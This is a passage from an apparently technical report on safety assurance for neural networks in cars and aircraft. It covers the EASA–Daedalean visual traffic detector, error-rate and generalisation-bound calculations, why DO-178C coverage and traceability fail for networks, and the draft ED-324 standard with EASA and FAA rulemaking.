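In one of their examples, Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a cable under the road could keep a car in its lane, and that lidar or radar with a few fixed rules could prevent collisions. The cable would have to be in every road where the car drives. The collision rule is more practical, but it has to trade missed obstacles against ghost braking. A rule that brakes for every lidar or radar reflection misses few obstacles, but it also brakes for spray, a plastic bag or a metal plate in the road. To distinguish the bag from a child, the checker needs the kind of recognition that led the developers to use a neural network.

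A limiter does not fill this gap, because a network that overlooks a pedestrian gives a normal command to keep driving. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged this difficulty for guards against collisions. Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, for example in autonomous driving. They add that a developer who then cannot provide the necessary assurance is stuck.

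The BMW example combines both strategies. The program that normally drives the car and keeps the ride comfortable is not safety-critical, because the three sensor channels can override it with emergency braking. The distance check in each channel and the vote among the channels are simple enough for conventional ASIL B development. But each check relies on a neural network to find and track the obstacle, so meeting the target of one failure in two million encounters still depends on how reliable the three networks are and how rarely they fail together.

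## Visual detection of air traffic: the EASA and Daedalean study

BMW's car compares data from three kinds of sensor, but an aircraft with a single camera can only compare each image with earlier ones. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, examined such a design in their second joint project, from July 2020 to May 2021. Their first project had proposed learning assurance, which is planned work on data, training and verification in place of the code-level assurance that is not possible for a trained model. The report on the second project, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), analyses a neural network that detects other aircraft.

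The public edition lists every failure condition and its severity but omits the tracking calculation, the fault trees and the assurance levels for confidentiality. Daedalean published similar material about a sister product, which guides landings by camera, in a report for the FAA. That report, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), gives the arithmetic that connects single images to a whole approach.

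### The detector and the software around it

Most collision-warning equipment relies on other aircraft to transmit signals. Some gliders and drones carry no transmitter, so Daedalean's system searches for them with a camera. The system supplements the existing equipment.

The camera takes 12-megapixel images. Conventional software masks out any visible part of the aircraft carrying the camera, evens out brightness and contrast, and cuts each image into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. The network processes one tile at a time and draws a box around each aircraft it detects, with a category (such as drone or helicopter) and a confidence.

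A tracker, also conventional software, links the boxes from successive images. A new detection starts a tentative track, and further detections confirm it. The pilot receives only confirmed tracks, each with an estimated position and time to collision. If the network then misses the aircraft, the tracker extrapolates the aircraft's path for a while before dropping the track.

Cima and colleagues designed the network without memory. Ordinary software handles everything that depends on time, and engineers can analyse that software with established methods. The network's task is still hard, because a distant helicopter may fill only one of the image's 12 million pixels.

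The system works in daylight and good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground, in airspace where air traffic control may not be able to warn of a collision. Cima and colleagues considered using it either to advise a pilot or to provide input to a computer that flies the aircraft without one.

### Failure conditions and the level they imply

The hazard assessment separates failures the system reports from failures it does not. It also often separates flights with another aircraft on a collision course (a "threat") from flights without one. The table summarises the main results. The same class appears in both columns where the assessment does not distinguish between threat and no threat.

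| Failure | Pilot, no threat | Pilot, threat | Autonomous, no threat | Autonomous, threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lost, reported | minor | minor | minor | hazardous |
| Detection lost, unreported | major | hazardous | hazardous | catastrophic |
| Wrong traffic data, reported | minor | minor | hazardous | hazardous |
| Wrong traffic data, unreported | major | hazardous | catastrophic | catastrophic |

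Reporting a failure makes it less severe in every case, often by two classes, because a pilot who knows that the system has failed can look out of the window more carefully. The ratings assume that pilots stay just as alert when the system seems to work. If they came to rely on it and looked out less, an unreported failure would be more dangerous than its rating.

Under the usual rule that the worst credible failure sets the level, the advisory system needs Level B and the autonomous one Level A. Yet Daedalean is seeking certification of its advisory product at Level C, the level for major conditions. The published documents do not settle why, but one possible explanation is that the hazardous class applies only when another aircraft is on a collision course, and the developers allowed for how rarely this happens.

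The landing system has no such discrepancy. When it only advises the pilot, its worst failure is undetected wrong guidance, which Balduzzi and colleagues rate as major because the pilot can see the runway. They assign Level C to this guidance and Level A to the same function in an autonomous aircraft, which could fly into the ground if the guidance were wrong.

Cima and colleagues argue that the network, the tracker and the detector for unfamiliar images together need a high safety level, even if a simpler system supervises them. Winther and Fredriksen instead recommend assigning the safety level to a conventional safety function, so that the AI needs none.

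The disagreement is partly about applications. Cima and colleagues accept supervision where it is feasible, for example when satellite positioning can show that a taxiing aircraft has left the centre line. For air traffic, they see the same difficulty that Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged for collision guards, which is that the monitor would itself have to detect the aircraft the network missed. Even a perfect monitor would only reveal the network's failures, without making them less frequent. They conclude that the effort is better spent on the network.

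### From missed images to missed aircraft

The public edition does not give a permitted error rate per encounter, but one can be derived from the severity classes. A hazardous condition may occur at most 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour. If a pilot meets an aircraft on a collision course once in 1,000 hours (an illustrative figure), the system may miss at most one such aircraft in 10,000. Level C corresponds to 10⁻⁵ per hour, which would allow one miss in 100.

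The acceptable failure rate of the network on a single image depends on the tracker. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a tracker that processes six images a second and confirms a runway after a set number of consecutive detections, five in their example. With that setting, it misses an object completely if the network never detects the object in five images in a row. They assume that misses in different images are independent.

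The second column of the table below applies their rule to an aircraft that stays in view for 50 images, or 8.3 seconds. Any detection in that time counts as a success, even one too late to avoid a collision.

| Images in which the network misses the aircraft | Aircraft missed, independent misses | Aircraft missed, persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻³ |
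| 15% | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 20% | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.0 × 10⁻³ |

If misses are independent from one image to the next, even a network that overlooks the aircraft in 15% of images could meet the target of at most one missed aircraft in 10,000 encounters.

Balduzzi and colleagues also calculate how often the tracker loses an object it has already found. If it drops the track after k consecutive misses, the probability of losing it at least once in N images is about

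N × (1 − p) × pᵏ

where p is the probability of a miss in one image. A five-minute track has 1,800 images. With p = 0.1, the result is 0.016 for k = 5 and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for k = 10. Waiting less than a second longer before dropping the track appears to make the system 100,000 times better.

This improvement depends entirely on independence, which Balduzzi and colleagues assume "for simplicity". They say that a complete assessment would include correlations. In their own measurements from real approaches, the errors of a second network, which measures the runway's position and shape in the image, stayed correlated for about three seconds on average, or 18 images at six a second.

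The last column of the table of missed aircraft applies that correlation to the misses, using a simple model in which the result for each image depends only on the result for the one before. At a miss rate of 10%, 91% of misses are followed by another. The network then overlooks about one aircraft in 500, nearly 2,000 times as many as with independent misses. To meet the target of one in 10,000, it would have to miss the aircraft in fewer than 1% of images. In the same model, a tracker that drops an object after ten misses would lose an established track about seven times in five minutes.

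The model uses a correlation taken from a different kind of error, so the exact figures are uncertain. Cima and colleagues distinguish between errors that recur from image to image and isolated errors that a change of a few pixels would remove. Errors recur when the conditions are difficult or rare in the training data. Cima and colleagues want developers to measure performance separately under different operating conditions, find where errors persist, and eliminate those errors with better training data.

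The estimate for false alarms has the same weakness. Random false detections look like a moving object only if they fall close together in successive images. If the network makes a false detection in 10% of images, and the detections must all lie within 1% of the image area, the formula of Balduzzi and colleagues gives a probability of at most (0.01 × 0.1)⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, for five in a row.

But most of the false detections in their flight tests were of real objects on the ground that resembled runways, and these objects look the same in every image. Similarly, the traffic detector repeatedly mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-like mast.

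At Level C, every row of the table meets the limit of one missed aircraft in 100, even with persistent misses. At least with these illustrative numbers, whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the choice between a major and a hazardous classification.

### What a generalisation bound can guarantee

These calculations need the miss rate in use, but testers know only the rate in their test images. A generalisation bound limits the difference between the two. It has the form

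error in use ≤ error in the test + ε

and holds with probability 1 − δ, where ε is a safety margin and δ is the chance that the test images happened to be unusually easy.

Some bounds use the structure of the network and its training data instead of separate test images. They are too weak for a safety argument. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one for ImageNet that guarantees an accuracy of just over 5% for a network that achieves 65% in validation. They therefore rely on bounds based on testing. For errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they use

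ε = √2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

where n is the number of test images and erf⁻¹ is a standard function, about 4.1 for the very small δ they chose. With a cautious σ of 5 and a million images, ε is 0.029. (Both are in multiples of the uncertainty that the network states for its own output.) For one of the six quantities that describe the runway in the image, the average error in validation was 0.284. The average in use would then lie between 0.255 and 0.313.

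This is a narrow range, but Balduzzi and colleagues did not have a million test images. They assumed, "optimistically" in their word, that a test that large would give the same averages as their smaller validation set. They also left out one runway on which the network was consistently wrong, probably because of too little training data. Collecting the million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and 20 people would need about six weeks to label them.

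A miss is a yes-or-no event, so it needs a different formula. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With a million independent images and δ = 10⁻⁷, ε is 0.0028. A network that missed the aircraft in 5% of test images would miss it in at most 5.3% of images in use. If misses were independent from image to image, that rate would easily be low enough for Level B.

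However, the images in a video are not independent. If errors persist for 18 images, a million images are worth only about 56,000 independent ones, and the margin ε rises to 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. Persistent misses also lower the permitted miss rate to less than 1%. The margin alone then exceeds the permitted rate, so even a perfect test result would not meet Level B by this formula. A sharper formula for rare errors would be enough to show that the network meets Level B if it missed almost nothing. The margin matters little for the Level C limit in this example, because a miss rate near 20% is still acceptable.

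Every bound of this kind applies to an average over the conditions in the test. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the possible positions of the landing aircraft into 1,000 cells and found that their data had images in about 700 of them. The empty cells were mostly dangerous positions, such as a steep approach far to one side of the runway. A small average error over the other cells is weak evidence of a small error in these, where an aircraft may need the guidance most.

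### Recognising unfamiliar images

A bound also stops applying when the camera captures something unlike the test images. Cima and colleagues therefore treat the detection of out-of-distribution inputs as an essential part of the system. They describe three ways to do it:

- Compare known conditions, such as altitude, location and time of day, with the specified ones.
- Measure properties of the image, such as brightness and contrast. This works best on small regions, since glare may hide an aircraft in one corner of an otherwise normal picture.
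- Train a model to summarise each image in a few numbers and look for unusual summaries.

All three reduce the image to a simpler summary, because one tile consists of 786,432 numbers. An unusual summary is evidence that the image is unusual, but unusual images can also have ordinary summaries. Correcting the image can make this problem worse. If software brightens a dark picture to the expected level, the picture will pass the brightness check even though the lost detail is still missing.

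Balduzzi and colleagues tested a monitor for the landing system that scores each image and rejects any that score above a threshold. The table shows their results for three thresholds. They call rejected images "positive", but the way the figures change with the threshold makes sense only if accepted images are the positive cases, so "positive" means accepted in the table.

| Threshold | Runway images accepted | Accepted images without a runway |
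|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 96.4% | 1.4% |
| 1.06 | 99.1% | 12.4% |

The last column depends on how many images without a runway the test contained, so it would be different in service. All the unfamiliar images were false detections from earlier flights. The test therefore shows that the monitor can often distinguish a road from a runway, but not how it would respond to a dirty lens or a kind of terrain that nobody had photographed.

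For the safety assessment, the developer needs the probability that an unfamiliar image gets past the monitor. Cima and colleagues require a careful estimate, with a statistical analysis similar to that of the network. This estimate is difficult to provide because there is no random sample of images that nobody anticipated. Developers can collect many unusual images, but they cannot know how well these represent the ones the system will encounter.

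The monitor also needs a high assurance level. Balduzzi and colleagues assign it the same level as the landing guidance, C with a pilot and A without one, because a failed monitor would leave wrong guidance unreported. A monitor that rejects too much can also create a hazard, because in the autonomous traffic detector even a reported loss of detection is hazardous if another aircraft is approaching.

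In the landing system, a filter combines each new measurement from the network with a prediction from the aircraft's recent movement. It gives the measurement less weight when the network's uncertainty estimate is higher, so an overconfident network would pull the estimated position towards its errors. Cima and colleagues therefore require developers to check calibration, and note that modern networks often fail this check unless they are corrected after training.

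The landing system combines several networks and treats their disagreement as additional uncertainty. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the combined estimate was too cautious on average, which is safer than being overconfident. Its errors followed a normal distribution closely in the middle but less closely at the extremes, where the large errors that endanger an aircraft lie. Cima and colleagues add that the network's own uncertainty estimate is meaningful only for familiar images, so it cannot replace the monitor.

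### Later work on the evidence

EASA followed these studies with a two-year research project on Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out with EU funding, examining how to show that data are representative and that a model generalises and is robust. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's 2024 announcement of the final report, the team reviewed existing methods, assessed some of them on complex aviation examples and proposed a general development process.

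The study produced candidate methods. EASA used the first findings in its guidance for applicants and planned to use the rest in drafting rules. The announcement gives no generalisation margin or robustness score sufficient for a particular assurance level, so an applicant would still have to justify one.

More recent work suggests that this gap remains. In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, Dalla Corte (2026) finds it unclear which methods are both strict enough for aviation and practical. The thesis proposes measuring how often an error exceeds a fixed tolerance. This is closer to a failure rate than an average error is, since an average can hide a few very large mistakes.

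Level A, the highest level, is still a subject for research. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) wrote a safety argument for a hypothetical network that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. They assumed Level A to test their method on a demanding case, and they warned that existing standards may not be adequate for such systems.

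### The product and its certification

Daedalean developed the traffic detector into two products that advise a pilot: PilotEye for aeroplanes (with the American manufacturer Avidyne) and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. According to Daedalean's published roadmap, the company applied for certification in December 2021, and by April 2022 both the FAA and EASA had issued documents setting out the special questions the application raised. At the time, the company expected Level C certification in 2023.

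Certification of PilotEye has taken longer than expected. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (June 2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of four planned audits and that Daedalean expected approval by the end of that year. In October 2025 the pilots' association AOPA still described PilotEye as undergoing certification by both agencies. No approval appears to have been publicly announced since.

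The supplier directory SourceHere lists more than 1,200 hours of flight tests for the helicopter version. At 95% confidence, 1,200 hours without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 2.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is 250 times the limit for a major condition. Flight hours alone therefore cannot justify Level C, and the justification has to come from the development process and from calculations like those above.

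Destinus, a maker of military drones, has bought Daedalean. Sacra's *Daedalean Centers Autonomy at Destinus* describes Daedalean as its new owner's centre for autonomous flight, with software that must now work on the battlefield as well as satisfy aviation regulators.

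## DO-178C and the draft aviation standard that stops at level C

Daedalean's case for Level C has to depend largely on how the company developed its traffic detector. For conventional software, DO-178C lists the objectives that development must meet, such as "the source code is traceable to the requirements".

| Level | Objectives | Of these, checked independently | Structural coverage required |
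|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | 69 | 18 | statements and decisions |
| C | 62 | 5 | statements |
| D | 26 | 2 | none |
| E | 0 | 0 | none |

"Checked independently" means checked by someone other than the author. Most of the extra work comes between levels D and C, where the number of objectives more than doubles. Going from C to A adds nine objectives, but the number that need an independent check rises sixfold.

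### How traceability and coverage work in ordinary code

Suppose an aircraft must warn its pilot when it is about to land with the wheels up. Engineers turn this system requirement into high-level software requirements, and then into low-level ones precise enough to program from. At Level C and above, the developer must trace each requirement down to the code and back. This helps find functions that are missing because a requirement has no code, as well as code that has no requirement and may add a function nobody wanted.

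Testers derive tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests executed, which is called structural coverage. If a line never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line isn't meant to run in normal operation. An engineer can usually tell which by reading the code.

The stricter kinds of coverage concern the decisions in the code. Suppose the program sounds the warning if the wheels are up and the aircraft either is low or has its flaps set for landing.

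| Test | Wheels up | Low | Landing flaps | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Test 1 alone executes the statement that sounds the warning, which is enough for Level C. Level B also requires both outcomes of the decision, so it needs test 2 as well. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 show this for the wheels, 1 and 3 for the altitude, and 3 and 4 for the flaps. Trying every combination would take eight tests. For n conditions, MC/DC typically needs about n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ.

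### Why both lose their meaning for a network

The code that runs a trained network consists mainly of loops that multiply, add and apply a fixed function, and every image goes through all of them. In many networks the fixed function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, which is nearly the only decision in the program apart from the loop counters. One photograph produces thousands of positive and negative sums, so it exercises both outcomes of that decision. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace) points out that a single test can therefore satisfy the coverage requirement for Level A as easily as the one for Level C.

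An untrained network with random weights would get the same perfect score. The measurement still gives information about the code around the network, such as whether the tests reached the error handling, but not about whether the network can recognise an aircraft.

Traceability fails for a different reason. The loops in the code trace easily to a requirement such as "compute the layer's output", but the weights determine what the network detects, and no single weight traces to the requirement "detect helicopters". An engineer who deleted one weight could not tell from the requirements what should stop working. The developer also cannot find unwanted functions by searching for code that has no requirement. If the network has learned to classify traffic cones as helicopters, that behaviour is spread over the same weights as everything else it has learned.

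Level D avoids both problems, because DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage or tracing to source code at that level. At Level C, a network meets the coverage objective without providing useful evidence, and there is little source code to trace to.

### Neuron coverage

Researchers have tried to make coverage useful for neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines of code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen value for at least one test input. If one image activates 300 of a network's 1,000 neurons and a second activates 150 others, the two images together give a neuron coverage of 45%.

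Unlike code coverage, this score does not reach 100% with the first image. Full coverage is still a weak condition, because two images could in principle activate every neuron between them, while 1,000 neurons that are each on or off have about 10³⁰¹ possible patterns. The score also depends on the activation threshold the tester chose, so raising the threshold can lower the coverage without any change to the tests or the network.

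*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC to neural networks. In one version, a tester needs two inputs for each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. Between them, the earlier neuron must change sign, all others in its layer must keep theirs, and the later neuron must change sign in response. Two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million such pairs. Ordinary photographs rarely differ this precisely, so testers have to compute artificial inputs, and an aircraft's camera may never produce anything like them.

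No standard can yet set a sufficient level of neuron coverage, because nobody has shown how a given percentage relates to failures in service. Some evidence suggests that higher coverage may even make tests less effective. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that pushing test suites towards higher neuron coverage made them reveal fewer defects and made the inputs less natural.

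Incomplete neuron coverage is also harder to interpret than incomplete code coverage. An engineer can read an unexecuted line and decide what is missing. An inactive neuron might respond to snow, to a rare type of aircraft or to nothing useful, and its weights do not show which. The developer can add images until it activates, but still won't know which requirement was untested. For much the same reason, Bensalem and colleagues doubted that such measures relate to safety.

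### Learning assurance

Learning assurance bases the argument on the data and the training rather than the code. EASA's definition requires developers to show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and be sufficiently robust on new inputs. EASA set out this approach in its 2024 concept paper on AI that assists people or works with them. The paper gives applicants an early idea of what the agency expects.

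The work starts with the requirements and the operational design domain. Developers specify what the data must contain, collect and label them, and check that they are complete, correct and representative. They keep the training, validation and test sets separate. They then train the model, measure its performance on independent data, and estimate how much worse it could perform on unseen inputs. In its objectives, EASA asks for quantified bounds on this drop in performance, the kind of bound that Balduzzi and colleagues struggled with.

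After that, engineers move the model to the aircraft's computer. This computer may have less memory and use less precise numbers than the one that trained the model, so a network that missed 0.8% of aircraft in the laboratory might miss 1.1% in the air. The developer has to document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, checking a single piece of software or hardware is not enough, and engineers have to assess the model again after integrating it. EASA draws the sequence as a W because it adds a V-shaped cycle for data and training to the usual V-shaped cycle of design and verification.

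Engineers can record which data, settings and training run produced a particular version of the model, although they cannot trace a weight to a requirement. If the network mistakes cones for helicopters, they can use this record to find the training images of the helicopter with the cone-like mast. But they find the cause only after the error has appeared, whereas tracing code to requirements can reveal an unwanted function before anyone runs it.

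### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

DO-178C gained its authority because regulators in Europe and the United States accepted a single text written by an international committee. In 2019, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International formed a joint committee, which is trying to produce a text for machine learning that both sets of regulators will accept. Its document is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

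SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is the seventh draft of the standard. The first issue covers models that learn from labelled examples and stay unchanged in service. It applies to equipment on the ground and on crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but leaves out information security and human factors.

The draft standard's central concept is the machine learning constituent, a defined set of one or more models together with the data processing they need. For the traffic detector, this might include the network and the processing that cuts the image into tiles and turns the network's output into boxes. The constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware, or be part of one. DO-178C still applies to the individual pieces of software, and its sister document DO-254 to the hardware. The safety assessment of the aircraft as a whole continues as before.

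Measurements such as a miss rate describe the constituent, a category that no earlier standard had. An assessor can therefore compare them with a requirement on the constituent instead of treating them as properties of source code.

Developers must assess hazards first, and they may not use the standard if the assessment results in a level above C, or the equivalent in air traffic control. The committee says this limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. Within the limit, the effect on safety determines which objectives developers must meet and what evidence they must produce. For aircraft equipment, these requirements differ mainly between Levels C and D. The draft therefore does not show what learning assurance would add at Level B.

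If Daedalean's traffic detector for pilots is Level C, it falls just within ED-324's limit. But Daedalean and EASA's assessment includes hazardous conditions, which usually imply Level B. If the detector is Level B, Daedalean could not use ED-324.

### Where the performance figures enter

The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance at thresholds and acceptable error. They also describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. The two descriptions are compatible only if "correct" means meeting a requirement that allows some errors.

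In the earlier illustration, Level C allows the system to miss one in 100 aircraft on a collision course. Under this definition of correctness, the permitted error rate is part of the specification. If engineers pass the whole allowance to the constituent, a network that leads to 0.8% missed aircraft is correct and one that leads to 1.1% is incorrect.

Braband and Schäbe propose counting a network's errors as random failures, whereas the draft treats only the hardware as a source of random failures and handles the model as software. The draft's approach is closer to aviation practice, but the safety assessment still has to include the remaining 0.8%. If the engineers recorded only that the constituent had passed, they could later assume that it never misses anything.

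Engineers have to derive the threshold from the system's safety requirements, as in the example, because the draft does not supply it. The level determines how rigorous the development must be. A developer could therefore meet every process objective for Level C and still fail because the detector missed too many aircraft. A detector that missed none in a test would also fall short of Level C if its developers had no record of where the data came from.

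### A standard that is late

A first vote on the draft among SAE members ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited outside readers to comment until mid-September. The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Separate reports with supporting information and example applications are due in June 2027, so early users may have to work without them.

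Once published, ED-324 would still need recognition from regulators before it became an accepted way to get a product approved. EASA wants it to cover air traffic control as well as aircraft and to reflect experience from several applications. EASA also worried that the standard would arrive too late for EASA's own rules. The FAA's more basic concern is that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and has too little on evaluating the model they deploy.

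### EASA's proposed rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It responds to the European Union's AI Act and contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that learn from data. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, these include systems that learn without labelled examples, which the first issue of ED-324 leaves out.

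EASA's proposal sorts systems into AI Levels by how much authority they have. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. At AI Level 1 the system helps a person perceive or decide. At Level 2 it acts by itself under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The assurance requirements also depend on how severe a failure would be, as they do for conventional equipment. Daedalean's advisory detector would be AI Level 1, but some of its failures are hazardous, so keeping a pilot in charge does not guarantee a low assurance level.

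In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes the proposal as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems". The proposal also rules out learning during operation, so updates must be trained on the ground and go through a controlled change process. The statement does not give the highest permitted level, but Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's earlier position, which was to accept at first only constituents with no Level A or B items. EASA also grants no reduction merely because a network is a small part of a larger system.

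This second rule matters because aircraft designers can often lower the level of individual items. SAE's system development guideline, ARP4754, allows two sufficiently independent Level C items to support some Level B functions, whose failure would be hazardous. A network could otherwise be one of those items. EASA's rule does not clearly forbid this, but a developer would have to prove that the two items are independent, and two networks often fail on the same images.

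The public comment period on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, originally planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular fields such as aircraft design and aerodromes. Until the rules are in force, EASA can approve early applications under special conditions for each project.

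The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more than a limit on severity. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their processing. Read strictly, this would exclude most deep networks even at Level C. EASA asks for explanations suited to the person who needs them, which a developer can try to provide without explaining every weight.

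### Automation without a pilot

The agency's guidance has meanwhile advanced further than its rules. In June 2026 it released for comment a third issue of its concept paper, which adds material on Level 3 automation, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and systems that reason from explicit rules (EASA, 2026). Level 3 includes operations where the human user is remote or absent.

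For a safety-critical function, removing the person usually raises the assurance level. Cima and colleagues rated several failures of the autonomous traffic detector as catastrophic, which implies Level A. A limit at Level C would exclude the detector, even though the new concept paper covers its type of automation. The limit would still allow functions that work without a person but cannot do much harm when they fail, such as a drone choosing which crops to photograph. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve systems without a human override until 2050.

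The June paper may also let EASA relax the levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's personal essay on the paper's opening chapters, describes a "net safety benefit" provision, under which EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall. A special board would decide, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures.

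Such a rule might lower a traffic detector from Level B to Level C because it sometimes warns of an aircraft that the pilot would have overlooked. But the aircraft it misses would be as dangerous as before, and the benefit might shrink if pilots looked out of the window less. A developer would need to compare flights with and without the system, not just measure the detector's error rate.

### The FAA starts with one application

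The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap recommends starting with low-criticality functions, such as Level D advice to pilots, and with models that no longer learn once in service. Where existing methods do not fit, the agency agrees on a way to show compliance for the particular product and records it in an "issue paper".

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace product that recommends a cruising altitude. A conventional algorithm can calculate the altitude but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a small neural network instead. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is Level D. Collins submitted the network's design, its operating conditions, the origin of the data, the training procedure and the test results. The FAA approved an issue paper on how this evidence could satisfy its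 requirements.

The case shows that a network can fit into the existing process, but it avoids the hardest parts. At Level D, Collins did not need structural coverage or tracing to source code. Collins could presumably also test the network against the conventional algorithm, which can calculate the right answer for any input. A camera system has no such algorithm, so people have to label its images.

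For future applicants, the FAA has listed characteristics of a trained model that should become requirements. They are

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- its statistically expected error in use
- the confidence that its outputs deserve
- how much small changes to the input affect them
- how completely the data cover the permitted inputs.

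Testers already measure most of these. An applicant would specify a value for each and show that the deployed model achieves it. This is the closest that either regulator comes to treating dependability scores as certification evidence in their own right. But like ED-324, the list gives no values for a given level. As the FAA points out, a good process cannot compensate for high measured error, but the error is also hard to interpret without knowing how the test data was produced.

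### Is Level C the right limit?

Regulators have little operating experience with networks, and no accepted method yet replaces the missing traceability. If learning assurance proves weaker than expected, a limit at Level C keeps networks out of functions whose failure could kill people. The permitted failure rate is also 100 times lower at Level B than at Level C, which makes it much harder to show by testing that a model meets it.

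The table uses the earlier 95% rule for tests without failures. Its last column shows how many representative encounters the system would have to pass, assuming one dangerous encounter per 1,000 flight hours.

| Level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 300 |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 30,000 |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3 million |

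A developer could plausibly arrange 300 independent encounters, but the 30,000 needed for Level B would be very expensive with real aircraft, and simulated ones would require evidence that the simulator is realistic. DO-178C makes up for such gaps in test evidence with confidence in the design, but the steps from C to B and A mostly add stricter coverage and more independent checking. Stricter coverage adds nothing for a network, while independent checks of data and labels would help but would not reveal everything the network had learned.

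The strongest objection to the limit is that it depends only on the function, not on the network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined experimental networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. It proved that one of them would advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft was near and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. A camera network at Level C is unlikely to have a comparable proof. Yet ED-324 would admit the camera network, and would exclude the collision-avoidance network if its function were Level B.

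The limit also has a safety drawback. Bezzecchi and colleagues hope that machine learning will help helicopter crews find casualties and avoid unforeseen obstacles in poor visibility. If such a function is Level B, keeping it out of the cockpit prevents the accidents it would cause but also allows those it would have prevented. How much is lost depends on the alternative. A pilot with no other way to see a wire in fog loses more than one with a conventional warning system that works almost as well.

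There is already a good case for making an exception for small networks with a precise specification. A developer could compare the network with a reference algorithm, prove its most important properties, and check that the version on the aircraft's computer still has them. The proof would have to account for that computer's rounding errors, and the specification would have to be correct. These tasks are demanding, but engineers know how to approach them.

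Raising the limit for camera networks would take different evidence. Service experience at Level C is an obvious source, but it accumulates slowly. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 1,000 hours a year with the same version of the network, they would log 300,000 hours in less than four months but would need 30 years to log 30 million. Retraining the network would largely restart the count of hours. Those hours might also show that the network is only good enough for Level C, since a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would produce about ten failures a year across the fleet.

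Developers could gain experience sooner by running a network on ordinary flights without showing its output to the pilot. The June concept paper reportedly allows for these "shadow operations", which would expose the network to real weather and traffic at little risk. Someone would still have to find the aircraft that both the network and the pilot missed, perhaps by comparing the video with radar or transmitter records.

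The most useful evidence would show whether learning assurance predicts performance. Before a product enters service, regulators could require its developers to state how often it will miss an aircraft in each kind of weather, and later compare those figures with the recorded results. If the predictions were accurate for several products, including in conditions the developers had seldom tested, regulators would have reason to trust the method for a stricter level. EASA already expects systems to record data for safety monitoring, so Level C products could begin to provide this evidence as soon as they fly.

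## A separate integrity level for AI components

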